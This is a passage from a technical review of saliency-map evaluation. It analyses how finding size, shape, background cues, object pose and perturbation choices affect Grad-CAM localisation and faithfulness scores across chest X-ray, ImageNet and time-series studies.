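They rescaled each property to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a separate regression for each. Each coefficient is therefore the predicted change in IoU as the property goes from its lowest value to its highest.

| Property | Coefficient for IoU | 95% confidence interval |
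|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.566 | 0.526 to 0.606 |
| Elongation | −0.425 | −0.497 to −0.354 |
| Irregular shape | −0.256 | −0.292 to −0.219 |
| Number of instances | −0.115 | −0.220 to −0.010 |

Maps overlapped more with radiologists' outlines, as measured by IoU, when findings were larger, and less when findings were long or irregular. All three effects were similar for hit rate. The number of instances had no significant effect on either measure. Its interval for IoU narrowly excludes zero, but the significance tests were stricter than the intervals because they corrected for testing several properties.

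The preprint's abstract nevertheless listed multiple instances as a third characteristic of findings on which saliency maps fell far short of the human benchmark. The abstract of the journal article by Saporta and colleagues names only small size and complex shape. The claim about multiple instances was based on the gap in hit rate between Grad-CAM and the radiologists, which grew with the number of instances (0.470, with an interval from 0.114 to 0.825).

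But Grad-CAM's hit rate hardly changed, with a coefficient of −0.051. If all these regressions used the same X-rays, the radiologists' coefficient must be 0.470 − 0.051, or about 0.42. The gap grew mainly because the radiologists did better. Perhaps a person who has to mark one point can pick the clearest of several areas.

### Why coarse maps suit large findings

Saporta and colleagues suggest that the maps may do badly because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. They give its size as 14 by 14, so on a typical X-ray, about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell covers a square about 143 pixels across.

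A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a finding is a square and that its map is centred exactly on it, but blurring adds one cell on every side. If the finding is s cells wide, the highlighted area is s + 2 cells wide and contains the whole finding, so

IoU = s² / (s + 2)².

A finding that covers 1% of the image is a tenth as wide as the image, or 1.4 cells. Its map is 3.4 cells wide, so the IoU is (1.4/3.4)², or about 0.17. A finding that covers 25% of the image is 7 cells wide and its map is 9 cells wide, so the IoU is about 0.60. The table also includes a medium-sized finding and two other grids.

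| Share of image covered | 10 by 10 grid | 14 by 14 grid | 20 by 20 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 4% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The 10 by 10 grid may be closer to what the study used. Chapagai and colleagues report that DenseNet-121 ends in a 10 by 10 grid for X-rays 320 pixels wide, and Saporta and colleagues also used 320 pixels.

Shape matters for the same reason. On the 14 by 14 grid, a tube ten cells long and a fifth of a cell wide also covers about 1% of the image. One cell of blur on every side makes its map 12 by 2.2 cells, so the IoU falls to 0.08, less than half the square's.

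The grid can also lower a tube's hit rate. The brightest point usually lies near the centre of a cell, but the tube could cross that cell anywhere. Even when the brightest point is in the right cell, it would land on the tube only about one time in five. This could explain much of the poor result for support devices without any fault in the network.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid explains its results for lung lesions less well. A compact lesion that covers 1% of the image is wider than a grid cell, so a correctly centred map should still score a hit, yet Grad-CAM's hit rate for lesions was far below the radiologists'. Some of the maps must have peaked in the wrong place, and either the network or the method could have caused this.

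### What the regressions can't separate

Each regression included only one property, although the properties tend to occur together. For example, a thin strip of fluid along the edge of a lung is both small and elongated. If IoU depended only on size, elongation would still get a negative coefficient as long as elongated findings tended to be small.

The regressions also don't separate size from class. The final version of the study rescales each property within each finding, so the smallest lesion and the smallest enlarged heart both have a size of 0. The size coefficient therefore mainly compares large and small cases of the same finding. It doesn't directly show that enlarged hearts have better maps than lesions because they are larger, although the calculation above makes this likely. A stronger analysis would put all four properties into one regression, measure size on the same scale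 for every finding, and add a separate term for each finding.

Pooling findings can also hide real changes. Chapagai and colleagues compared maps from different hospitals, measuring how strongly each map concentrated on the chest relative to the chest's share of the image. With all findings pooled, DenseNet-121's maps were about as concentrated at Stanford as at the hospital that had supplied the training X-rays. But for five of the six findings taken separately, the maps were significantly less concentrated at Stanford. Pooling hid this change because the mix of findings differed between the hospitals.

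Saporta and colleagues didn't test two other possible causes. Maps may be better for findings that are common in the training data. They may also be better for findings that are always in the same place, such as an enlarged heart, than for findings such as lesions, which can be almost anywhere in the lungs.

### Findings that are always in the same place

A study of language models that accept images gives some idea of how much a fixed location could help. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) laid an 8 by 8 grid over the CheXlocalize X-rays, named a finding that was present and asked each model for the cell where it was most prominent. The models didn't produce saliency maps, but their answers were scored against the same reference outlines. A hit generally required the outline to cover at least half of the chosen cell.

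| Hit rate | Average over nine findings |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% |
| Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% |
| MedGemma | 17.7% |
| Random cell | 11.9% |

GPT-4 did poorly overall, but it was right for 89.1% of enlarged hearts. For enlargement of the heart and the central part of the chest around it, GPT-4's hit rate was 92.3%, compared with 81.8% for Grad-CAM. For enlarged hearts, GPT-4 consistently chose central cells, where the heart usually is. It also chose central cells for fluid in the lungs, so it often picked the heart instead. GPT-5's choices varied more between X-rays. It did better than GPT-4 on fluid in the lungs but worse on enlarged hearts, at 72.0%.

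A high hit rate for a finding with a fixed location is therefore weak evidence that a map responds to the particular X-ray. Grad-CAM uses the network's response to each image, but a network could learn to rely on the same central area in every patient. One could check this by scoring each patient's map against the outline from another patient with the same finding. If the score hardly fell, the map would show little more than where the finding usually is.

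### Confidence

Saporta and colleagues also found that IoU rose with the network's predicted probability of a finding. This held for all ten findings, though the evidence was weaker for the two rarest. Over all 2,365 cases, the rank correlation was 0.285. In a regression, a rise in probability from 0 to 1 corresponded to an increase of only 0.109 in IoU (0.083 to 0.135). The rank correlation was higher within some findings, such as fluid around the lungs (0.690).

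Some of this link comes from how they scored the maps. For this analysis, they blanked any map whose probability was below a cut-off, so if the finding was present, a low-confidence map had an IoU of 0 even if it had highlighted the right place. When they used hit rate instead, on X-rays that all showed the finding, confidence was linked to better localisation for only four of the ten findings.

Individual cases can go against the trend. *SHAMSUL*, a 2023 study of chest X-rays, shows Grad-CAM maps for two examples of support devices. The device that the network was most confident about had a probability of 0.93 and an IoU of 0.18. The one with the best IoU, 0.32, had a probability of 0.63.

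The link with confidence may not hold for vision transformers either. Chapagai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 and a transformer, ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On the Stanford X-rays, DenseNet-121's hit rate rose from 0.541 for all outlined findings to 0.687 for those it had detected, while the transformer's fell from 0.368 to 0.151. The mix of findings may explain part of the drop, since the transformer detected none of the Stanford cases of fluid in the lungs.

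### Newer networks and methods

The transformer's maps were worse than DenseNet-121's at every site Chapagai and colleagues tested, including two hospitals in Hanoi.

| X-rays | Outlined findings | DenseNet-121 hit rate | ViT-B/16 hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 191 | 0.487 | 0.188 |
| Stanford | 827 | 0.541 | 0.368 |
| Hanoi | 1,243 | 0.327 | 0.224 |

On the 520 Stanford findings that the benchmark radiologists also marked, the hit rates were 0.575 for DenseNet-121, 0.381 for the transformer and 0.888 for the radiologists.

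Hit rates varied just as much between findings in this newer study. DenseNet-121's hit rate was 0.964 for enlarged hearts in the NIH X-rays but 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining in the Hanoi X-rays. In the NIH X-rays, the brightest point on the transformer's map never landed on a collapsed lung or an infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung). Results from different sites are hard to compare directly because the Stanford radiologists traced outlines while the others drew boxes, which are easier to hit.

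The transformer has a finer grid, at 20 by 20 cells compared with 10 by 10, so resolution can't explain why it did worse. Grad-CAM may suit it badly. Measurements from two other methods, LIME and SHAP, of how much the transformer's evidence was concentrated on the chest agreed moderately well, but those from Grad-CAM agreed poorly with both. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test attribution methods designed for transformers.

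Changing the localisation method can shrink the gap between findings without changing which are hardest to locate. *Learning Hierarchical Attention for Weakly-supervised Chest X-Ray Abnormality Localization and Diagnosis* (2021) compares three methods on eight findings, counting a finding as located if the IoU is at least 0.1. The oldest method located 94% of enlarged hearts and 14% of nodules. The next located 98% and 40%, and the newest 100% and 65%. Nodules were the hardest finding to locate for all three methods.

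*CLARiTy* (Statheros, Wang and Klein, 2025) made progress on nodules with a transformer built for localisation. The model learns a separate token for each finding, and its maps show that token's attention to each patch of the X-ray. A second part of the network, trained on outlines of organs and other regions of the chest, masks out areas where the finding is unlikely to be. A further step turns the map into a box, using settings fitted separately for each finding on X-rays with hand-drawn boxes.

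With X-rays 224 pixels wide, this method located 15.4% of nodules at an IoU of at least 0.5, while none of the methods it was compared with exceeded 1.3%. Its patches form a 14 by 14 grid. In the calculation above, a finding would have to cover about 12% of the image to reach an IoU of 0.5 on such a grid, and a typical nodule is far smaller. A close fit is therefore possible even on a coarse grid if the method can trim the blur, for example with a cut-off chosen for nodules.

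A finer grid alone also didn't help this transformer on average. X-rays 512 pixels wide give a grid of 32 by 32 patches, but an average of 29.5% of boxes across eight findings were located at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 30.3% for the smaller images. Statheros and colleagues measured only localisation, which the mask and the fitted settings could improve without making the maps more faithful.

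## Experiments that alter background, size, position or pose

The chest X-ray regressions linked small and elongated findings to worse maps, but those findings may also have differed in other ways. An experiment can isolate a cause by changing only one property of a picture. Most experiments of this kind record only the classifier's predictions, so they show what the network relies on but not always how this affects its maps.

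### Noise on the object or on the background

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIVAL10, a set of 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. Online workers outlined the object in every photograph. The researchers then added random noise to either the object or the background and measured the accuracy of various convolutional networks and vision transformers. Noise should reduce accuracy more when it is added to the region that a network relies on more.

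They summarise the result as relative foreground sensitivity:

(b − f) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m)),

where f is the accuracy with noise on the object, b is the accuracy with noise on the background, and m is the average of the two. If accuracy is 0.5 with noise on the object and 0.8 with noise on the background, then m is 0.65 and the sensitivity is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The value ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that noise on the background does more harm.

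The denominator is the largest gap possible for a given average accuracy. With an average of 0.65, the two accuracies can differ by at most 0.7, when they are 0.3 and 1. A model that resists noise well has an average closer to 1, so its largest possible gap is smaller. Accuracies of 0.90 and 0.96 therefore also give a sensitivity of 0.43, although the gap between them is only a fifth as large.

To compare classes, Moayeri and colleagues calculated a value for each photograph, using the probability of the correct class instead of accuracy. They show the results for four classes and five models of similar size. Ships and birds had low values across models, and noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object. (One passage names cats instead of birds, apparently by mistake.) Classes differed less for transformers, and transformers trained on a larger dataset were highly sensitive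 to the object in every class.

Adding equal noise to every pixel puts more total noise on the larger region. If an object covers a tenth of the picture, the background has nine times as many pixels, so its total noise is three times as large by the usual measure, the square root of the summed squares. When Moayeri and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal total noise on the object and the background, they found almost the same trends, though the classes differed slightly less.

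A low value doesn't necessarily mean that the background is evidence for the class, because adding noise to a suppressor would also make the predictions worse.

### Differences between models and between classes

Moayeri and colleagues also thresholded Grad-CAM maps at half their maximum and compared them with the object outlines. The average IoU varied little between models but much more between classes.

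The similarity between models is surprising because their relative foreground sensitivity differed widely. It was lowest for convolutional networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to their input, yet these networks' maps matched the objects well. A good match therefore doesn't show that a model relies mainly on the object.

The two kinds of evidence agree better for classes. Moayeri and colleagues searched for photographs whose saliency maps highlighted the object unusually little compared with the background, and found ships with the water and coasts highlighted and birds with the twigs and branches highlighted. They plot the IoU of each class but don't give the numbers or report how closely IoU follows sensitivity across the ten classes.

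Moayeri and colleagues report four other measures in their appendix. Two of them, the share of heat that falls on the object and a measure that combines many cut-offs, also showed large differences between classes. But birds and ships scored higher on a measure of how much of the object the hottest pixels cover. They think this is because the measure favours small objects.

Suppose, for example, that every map highlights 40% of its picture. If a bird fills 10% of its picture and lies entirely inside the highlighted area, the map covers all of the bird but has an IoU of only 0.25. If a truck fills 80% of its picture and contains the whole highlighted area, the map covers half of the truck and has an IoU of 0.5. The bird's map is therefore better by coverage but worse by IoU.

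### Labelling the evidence for each class

RIVAL10 treats everything outside the object as background. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, instead asked which specific features a network uses for each class. They call a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it only tends to appear with the object, as fingers do with a sticking plaster.

They examined 232 ImageNet classes. For each class, they chose the five neurons in a layer near the end of a network that contributed most to the class score, judged by average activation multiplied by the class's weight. For each neuron, online workers saw the five pictures that activated it most, with heat maps, and decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, to a separate object or to the background.

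The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes (40%) had at least one. For space bars, miniskirts and seat belts, all five features were judged spurious. The 40% figure may not hold for ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi selected classes with especially high or low accuracy.

They then tested an ordinary ResNet-50. For each neuron, they took the 65 of the class's training photographs that activated it most and added noise to the regions it marked. Without noise, the network recognised 95% of drakes (male ducks). Noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is lenient because a class needs only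 one such pair among its five features to meet it.

The spurious regions often received more noise in total, so Singla and Feizi also strengthened the noise on core features until the totals were similar. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost in six of their examples.

| Class | Spurious feature | Core feature, equal noise per pixel | Core feature, similar total noise |
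|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 46.2 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Lycaenid butterfly | 43.1 | 3.1 | 16.9 |
| Ostrich | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Coucal | 27.7 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| Jacamar | 21.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| House finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |

Singla and Feizi describe the trends as similar, but the order reverses for the last three birds. Neither comparison is clearly right, because equalising the total noise makes it much stronger on each pixel of the animal. The evidence that the network relies on the background is therefore good for drakes and ostriches but uncertain for house finches, which make up about half of RIVAL10's bird class.

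### Fifteen classes with strong background cues

Later labelling of almost all of ImageNet revealed 15 classes for which all five features were spurious. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) collected object outlines for these classes, which include ski, snorkel, hockey puck, sunglasses, howler monkey and baseball player.

They removed the object by painting it grey, painting a grey box over it, or covering it with a neighbouring piece of the picture. The table shows the accuracy of two networks whose final layers they had trained to choose among the 15 classes. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

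| Network | Unaltered | Grey object | Grey box | Neighbouring piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | 96.8% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% |

With so few classes to choose from, "hockey puck" is about the best label a network can give an ice rink without a puck. But even with all 1,000 ImageNet classes available, the transformer predicted the missing object's class for more than half of the pictures, several times the rate for the classes in RIVAL10.

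Grad-CAM's IoU was also much lower for these 15 classes than for RIVAL10 across all the models. It averaged 0.21 for the transformer in the table and 0.18 for the ResNet-50. This is fairly direct evidence that maps fit the object worse in classes with strong background cues. The maps may still be faithful to the network, which may recognise a hockey puck by the ice and the stick.

However, the objects in *Hard ImageNet* are also much smaller and less centred than those in RIVAL10, so Grad-CAM's coarse grid would lower their IoU even if the network used only the object. Howler monkeys and baseball players could help to separate the effect of object size from that of reliance on the background, because they are relatively large and central. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi suggest that the network relies on the background for these two classes because dense foliage and a baseball field are easy to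 recognise. If the maps for these classes also fit the objects badly, size would not be the whole explanation, but the study pools the IoU of all 15 classes.

Another way to separate the causes is to change the network and keep the pictures the same. The researchers retrained the final layer with noise added to the backgrounds and an extra penalty for responding to them. At the lower of two noise levels, the transformer's relative foreground sensitivity rose from −0.19 to 0.02 and its IoU from 0.209 to 0.216. For ResNet-50, sensitivity rose from −0.18 to −0.08 and IoU from 0.184 to 0.204.

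Object size can't explain these gains, since the objects were the same. But the gains in IoU are small, so either most of the poor fit has other causes or retraining one layer left most of the reliance on the background in place. The second explanation is plausible, because the retrained transformer was still 81% accurate with the object painted grey.

### Does the reliance come from the model or its training data?

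*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) avoids artificial edits by using real photographs that show a cue without the object. A classifier that ignores the cue should give these photographs a lower score for the class than photographs that show the object. All the models trained only on standard ImageNet did badly on this test. The study concludes that spurious features come mainly from the training set rather than the classifier, which would explain why many networks have trouble with the same classes.

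The effect of removing the background can depend on the type of model. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examines classifiers that reuse an image generator and choose an answer by how well it can reconstruct the picture. When the researchers removed the backgrounds, the diffusion classifier's accuracy fell to 81.3%, while a baseline model's stayed about the same, at 97.1%.

Differences between classes also appear in models that combine images with language. *SpurLens* (2025) compared how well five such models recognised an object with and without a likely cue. The gap ranged from 4 to 25 percentage points across the models for the American alligator, and from 0 to 7 for the indigo bunting, a small bird. These figures probably overstate the typical effect, because the study considered 32 possible cues for each class and reported the one with the largest gap.

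### Changing the size, position and background

Unlike the studies above, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, changed the object's size. They cut a rectangle around the object out of each ImageNet picture and used an image-editing model to fill the hole with plausible background. They then pasted the rectangle at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, onto either its own background or one from another picture.

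The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, a fairly recent convolutional network, which scored 85.9% on unaltered pictures.

| Share of picture covered | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| 14% | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 25% | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |

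Position mattered less than size. Moving the object to the corner lowered scores by 3 to 10 points, while changing the background lowered them by 12 points for large central objects and 39 points for small ones.

Class activation mapping relies on a class score that sums contributions from every position in the image, which suggests one reason why object size can matter. An object that covers 6% of the image has about a quarter as many positions as one that covers 25%, and the background has more. The background can therefore outweigh the smaller object even if the network gives each feature the same weight in both cases.

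Newer designs also did badly on small objects in the corner of another background, where two transformers, Hiera and MViTv2, scored only 1.3% and 1.4%. But further training on equal numbers of pictures from all 12 conditions raised a ResNet-50's score in this condition from 6.8% to 54.5%.

Fatima and colleagues also filled in the objects without pasting them back, to see which classes ConvNeXt-Base could recognise from the background alone. Accuracy stayed high for snorkel, bobsled, gondola, canoe, volleyball, basketball, maypole, potter's wheel, geyser, bearskin and yellow lady's slipper (a flower). Accuracy was low for classes that depended on the object, and from these they selected nine dog breeds and the box turtle.

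They then put the dogs and turtles on backgrounds from the first group. For large central objects, ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy fell from 83.2% on the original backgrounds to 45.4%. For small objects in the corner, it fell from 38.6% to 1.0%.

Accuracy without the object tended to be higher for ImageNet classes with small or off-centre objects. The correlation was weak, so size and position alone don't reliably identify classes with strong background cues. Fatima and colleagues expected a weak correlation because some objects are harder to recognise than others even from their own features.

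One limitation is that the pasted rectangles include some of the original surroundings and have visible edges. Even large central objects pasted onto their own background were 6 points harder to recognise than in the unaltered pictures. The filled-in backgrounds may also still contain objects that ImageNet's boxes missed.

*Corner Cases* measures recognition and includes a few Grad-CAM maps as illustrations, without scoring them. One is of a tench that the network recognised in the centre but mistook for a zucchini when it was off-centre. A map for "tench" could mark the fish accurately even when "zucchini" had the higher score. The same pictures would also suit a test of maps, because the researchers know exactly where they put each object. They could measure how the share of heat inside the rectangle changes with size, position and background.

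### Backgrounds that several classes share

Samuel and colleagues noted that many of their photographs of 20 animals had similar backgrounds. Similar backgrounds could affect saliency maps quite differently from distinctive ones.

A distinctive background can lower localisation even when the saliency maps are faithful, because the model can use the background to identify the class. A background shared by many classes is less useful for distinguishing them, so localisation should be better for those classes, other things being equal.

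The dog breeds in *Corner Cases* fit this prediction. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds, and people photograph many of them on the same kinds of lawns and sofas. A garden may suggest a dog, but not whether it is a Chihuahua or a basset. Far fewer classes appear on canals, so a canal is more useful for identifying a gondola.

A background shared by several classes is stronger evidence when the task has many other classes. If all classes are equally common and a background appears equally often in 20 out of 1,000 classes and nowhere else, seeing it raises the probability of each of the 20 from 0.1% to 5%, so it is still very useful. In a task with only 20 classes, a background that ten of them share raises the probability of each from 5% to 10%. A lake in the background can therefore be strong evidence in ImageNet but weak evidence in a small survey of animals.

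The network can also rely on a shared background more for some classes than for others. In Singla and Feizi's data, one neuron was a spurious feature for the drake, hippopotamus, black swan, American coot and red-breasted merganser, so it probably responds to water. Adding noise to the regions it marked lowered accuracy by 41.5 points for drakes and 27.7 for hippopotamuses, but by less than 5 for each of the other three. Perhaps the bodies of those three birds give the network better evidence.

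Shared backgrounds could make maps harder for people to match with a class. If the water is bright in the maps for "drake", "coot" and "merganser", it doesn't help people choose between them, although it may be real evidence for all three. Dissimilar classes can also share features. Singla and Feizi found that the junco, a bird, and the titi, a monkey, shared tree branches as a feature, and that plates and ice cream shared food.

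Testing this requires changing which classes share a background. Researchers could train one network on photographs of ducks, coots and swans, and another on the same duck photographs plus photographs of camels and lizards. Only the second network could use water to tell ducks from the other classes. If sharing a background improves localisation, the first network's duck maps should fit the bird more closely. People might still find those maps harder to match with the right class.

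Two newer datasets could help with parts of this problem. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tests CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on 33 classes, from black swans to dishwashers. It places them all on the same set of backgrounds, so differences between classes can't come from different settings. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) gives all objects of a class backgrounds from one other class and measures the effect across many classifiers. Earlier tests usually varied the background between pictures. Fixing the pairing makes it easier to see whether a particular background makes a particular class harder to classify.

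### Moving the same picture

Samuel and colleagues also mentioned that their animals appeared in varied positions. In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) tested a related property, whether a map moves with its image. If someone flips a photograph of a flamingo and the network still classifies it as a flamingo, the map should flip too.

Consistency, one of the two measures that COSE combines, is the average similarity between the maps for a picture and an altered version of it, when the network gives the same answer to both. If the alteration flips, rotates or shifts the picture, Daroya and colleagues undo that change in the second map before comparing the two. They also alter properties such as brightness, contrast and blur, which should not affect the map.

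Sensitivity is the average difference between two maps when the network's answer changes, either because the picture was altered or because one map comes from an earlier stage of training. Unlike class sensitivity, it never compares two maps for the same network and picture.

The COSE score is twice the product of consistency and sensitivity, divided by their sum. If consistency is 0.8 and sensitivity is 0.5, the score is 0.8/1.3, or 62%. A method that left every map blank would be perfectly consistent, but it would score 0 because its sensitivity would be 0.

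The scores in the table are averages over five datasets: everyday objects, small pictures in ten classes, birds, flowers and satellite images. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and Swin-T and ViT-B/16 are transformers. BlurIG and Guided IG are variants of Integrated Gradients.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.5% | 63.8% | 66.6% | 68.7% |
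| BlurIG | 60.7% | 59.3% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.3% | 61.4% | 63.4% | 65.6% |
| LIME | 58.0% | 59.6% | 61.9% | 61.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 53.7% | 56.5% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Guided IG | 50.6% | 55.7% | 52.6% | 58.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.9% | 63.4% | 55.3% | 58.6% |

Daroya and colleagues conclude that most methods explain transformers better than convolutional networks. The two transformers have a higher average score with every method, but this is partly because ResNet-50 scored so low. With Grad-CAM++, ConvNeXt scored higher than either transformer.

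The result doesn't contradict the chest X-ray study in which a transformer's maps located findings less accurately than DenseNet-121's did, because a map can flip and shift with the picture and still mark the wrong place.

Grad-CAM had the highest consistency, but with ResNet-50 it scored only 44.0% on the 200 bird species, compared with about 62% on each of the other datasets. Daroya and colleagues suggest that its large highlighted regions can't show the small differences between species. COSE may also be too strict for the bird dataset. If a network changes its answer from one sparrow to another because of the colour of the same wing, a faithful map could highlight the wing both times, which would count as poor sensitivity under COSE.

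### The missing test of pose

Shifting, flipping or rotating a photograph doesn't change the animal's pose. When a bird turns its head, however, its beak may disappear and the back of its neck may come into view. Grad-CAM can therefore be very consistent in COSE's tests and still come last, as it did in the survey by Samuel and colleagues, when people judge whether its maps mark the same parts in five different photographs of a species.

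No published experiment appears to vary only the poses within a class and score the maps. A narrow range of poses might not be an advantage. In *Hard ImageNet*, the howler monkey photographs with the strongest background cues all show the animal from below, against trees and sky. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi suggest that the viewpoint may itself be a cue. If so, a class with little variety in viewpoint could have worse localisation.

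Researchers could test the effect of pose directly with computer-generated pictures, because they can turn a 3D model of an animal without changing the lighting, the background or its size in the frame. *MAPS* (2026), a synthetic dataset for testing vision models in controlled 3D scenes, might be a starting point.

The experiment could use 20 animal classes, split at random into two groups of ten. One network would train on many poses of the first group but only side views of the second, and another would train on the reverse. Every class would have the same number of training pictures and the same mix of backgrounds. Both networks would then classify the same new side views, since the training pictures for every class would include that pose.

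The researchers would compare the two networks' maps for each test picture. Because the picture and the attribution method are the same, a difference that appeared consistently across several training runs would come from the variety of poses in training. If variety makes maps worse, a class's maps should score lower with the network trained on many poses of that class. The analysis should use only pictures that both networks classify correctly, because a drop in accuracy could also affect the maps.

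A second set of test pictures, showing unusual poses, would separate the effect of training on varied poses from the effect of explaining a picture with a difficult pose. The networks trained only on side views would probably do worse on these pictures, and the experiment would test whether their maps also got worse for the pictures they still recognised.

Researchers would need to score the maps for both localisation and faithfulness. If localisation falls but faithfulness stays the same, the network has probably begun to use different evidence. If faithfulness falls too, the attribution method may work less well on the altered images.

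Researchers could also use the 3D models to test whether saliency maps are consistent between poses. The software can match each pixel to a point on the animal's surface, so it could transfer the saliency values from each map onto the model. Researchers could then compare two poses using only the parts visible in both. Otherwise, a map would score lower for not highlighting a part, such as the beak, that is hidden in that pose.

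## Perturbation tests that favour some classes

Perturbation tests of faithfulness don't require outlines drawn by people, so researchers can run them on any class. But the tests replace parts of the image, and a model may treat the replacement as evidence for one class and against another. Two classes with equally good maps could then get different scores.

The most direct evidence that perturbation tests favour some classes comes from time series, which are sequences of measurements such as a recording of engine noise. The results may not carry over to photographs.

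### The test step by step

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, used a version of the test that compares two orders of alteration:

1. Compute a map for the class that the model predicts, and rank the parts of the input by importance.
2. Replace the most important part and record the model's probability for that class. Continue down the ranking, recording the probability after each step.
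3. Go back to the original input and do the same again, starting with the least important part.
4. At each step, subtract the probability in the most-important-first order from the probability in the least-important-first order. The average of these gaps is the degradation score.

As a formula,

DS = (1/m) Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ),

where m is the number of steps, Lᵢ is the probability after replacing the i least important parts, and Mᵢ is the probability after replacing the i most important ones. Suppose that the probabilities over three steps are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 in the first order and 0.60, 0.30 and 0.15 in the second. The gaps are 0.35, 0.60 and 0.70, so the degradation score is 0.55.

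The score ranges from −1 to 1. Zero means the order made no difference, and a negative score means the parts ranked lowest mattered more than those ranked highest.

A random map should average zero for every class, because its two orders are interchangeable. The subtraction therefore cancels any damage that a replacement does equally everywhere in the input, but the test can still be more sensitive for some classes than for others. If the model's confidence in a class hardly changes no matter what the researchers replace, even a perfect map for that class will score about zero.

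### Class differences in real signals

Baer and colleagues used four public datasets. FordA and FordB contain engine noise, Wafer contains sensor readings from semiconductor production, and ElectricDevices contains household electricity use. ElectricDevices has seven classes and the others have two. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset and computed maps for 300 test signals per class. They used five attribution methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and occlusion.

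The researchers replaced 2% of a signal at a time until they had replaced half of it. The replacements included zero, two kinds of random noise, a local average of nearby values, two transformations of the signal's own values, and a grid of constants from −2 to 2. The signals have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so zero is an average value.

The study reports the mean score over all signals and a class-adjusted score, which subtracts half the gap between the two classes from that mean. Because each class supplied the same number of signals, the mean for each class can be calculated from these two scores. The table shows the results for InceptionTime on FordB, with local averages as the replacement values.

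| Method | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.01 | −0.13 |
| Plain gradients | 0.02 | −0.16 |

Occlusion's overall mean of 0.10 is not representative of either class. The test clearly separated the five methods on class 1 but scored all of them near zero on class 0. Methods that differ so much on one class are unlikely to all produce equally uninformative maps for the other. More probably, the test scores any ranking for class 0 near zero, regardless of its quality.

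The other two-class datasets gave similar results. With occlusion maps and zeros as the replacement, the lower-scoring class averaged between −0.001 and 0.016 in all six combinations of dataset and network, while the other class averaged between 0.106 and 0.540. Classification errors can't explain the gap between classes, because it was largest on Wafer with InceptionTime, which classified 99.8% of the test signals correctly.

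On ElectricDevices, with the same method and replacement, the average gap between two classes was 0.21 for InceptionTime and 0.09 for ResNet. Each average covers 21 pairs of classes, so some pairs could have much larger gaps.

Baer and colleagues also found that the replacements with the best overall scores often had the largest class differences. This is partly because, when one class always scores about zero, the gap between the classes is about equal to the other class's score and the overall mean is about half of that, so the gap and the mean rise together.

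### When the replacement is evidence

Baer and colleagues suggest that the networks have learned to associate certain replacement values with certain classes. Suppose class 1 signals contain a tall pulse and class 0 signals contain no pulse. The network gives class 1 a probability of 0.95 if it finds a pulse and 0.05 if it doesn't.

In a signal of class 1, replacing the pulse with zeros lowers the probability of class 1 from 0.95 to 0.05. Replacing other parts doesn't change this probability, so a good map gets a high score. In a signal of class 0, the zeros never create a pulse, and they are consistent with the network's existing evidence for that class. The probability of class 0 therefore stays at 0.95 in both replacement orders, so every map scores zero.

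By contrast, a tall constant in a signal of class 1 could look like the pulse it replaced, so the probability of class 1 would stay high. In a signal of class 0, it could look like a pulse wherever it was placed, so the probability of class 0 would fall in both orders. Even a perfect map could then score close to zero for both classes.

The results on Wafer show that the replacement can matter this much. With the same InceptionTime network and the same occlusion maps, the two class means were 0.016 and 0.540 when the replacement was zero, but −0.419 and 0.011 when it was random noise. The published figures don't show which mean belongs to which class, but under either pairing, the mean of at least one class changed by more than 0.5.

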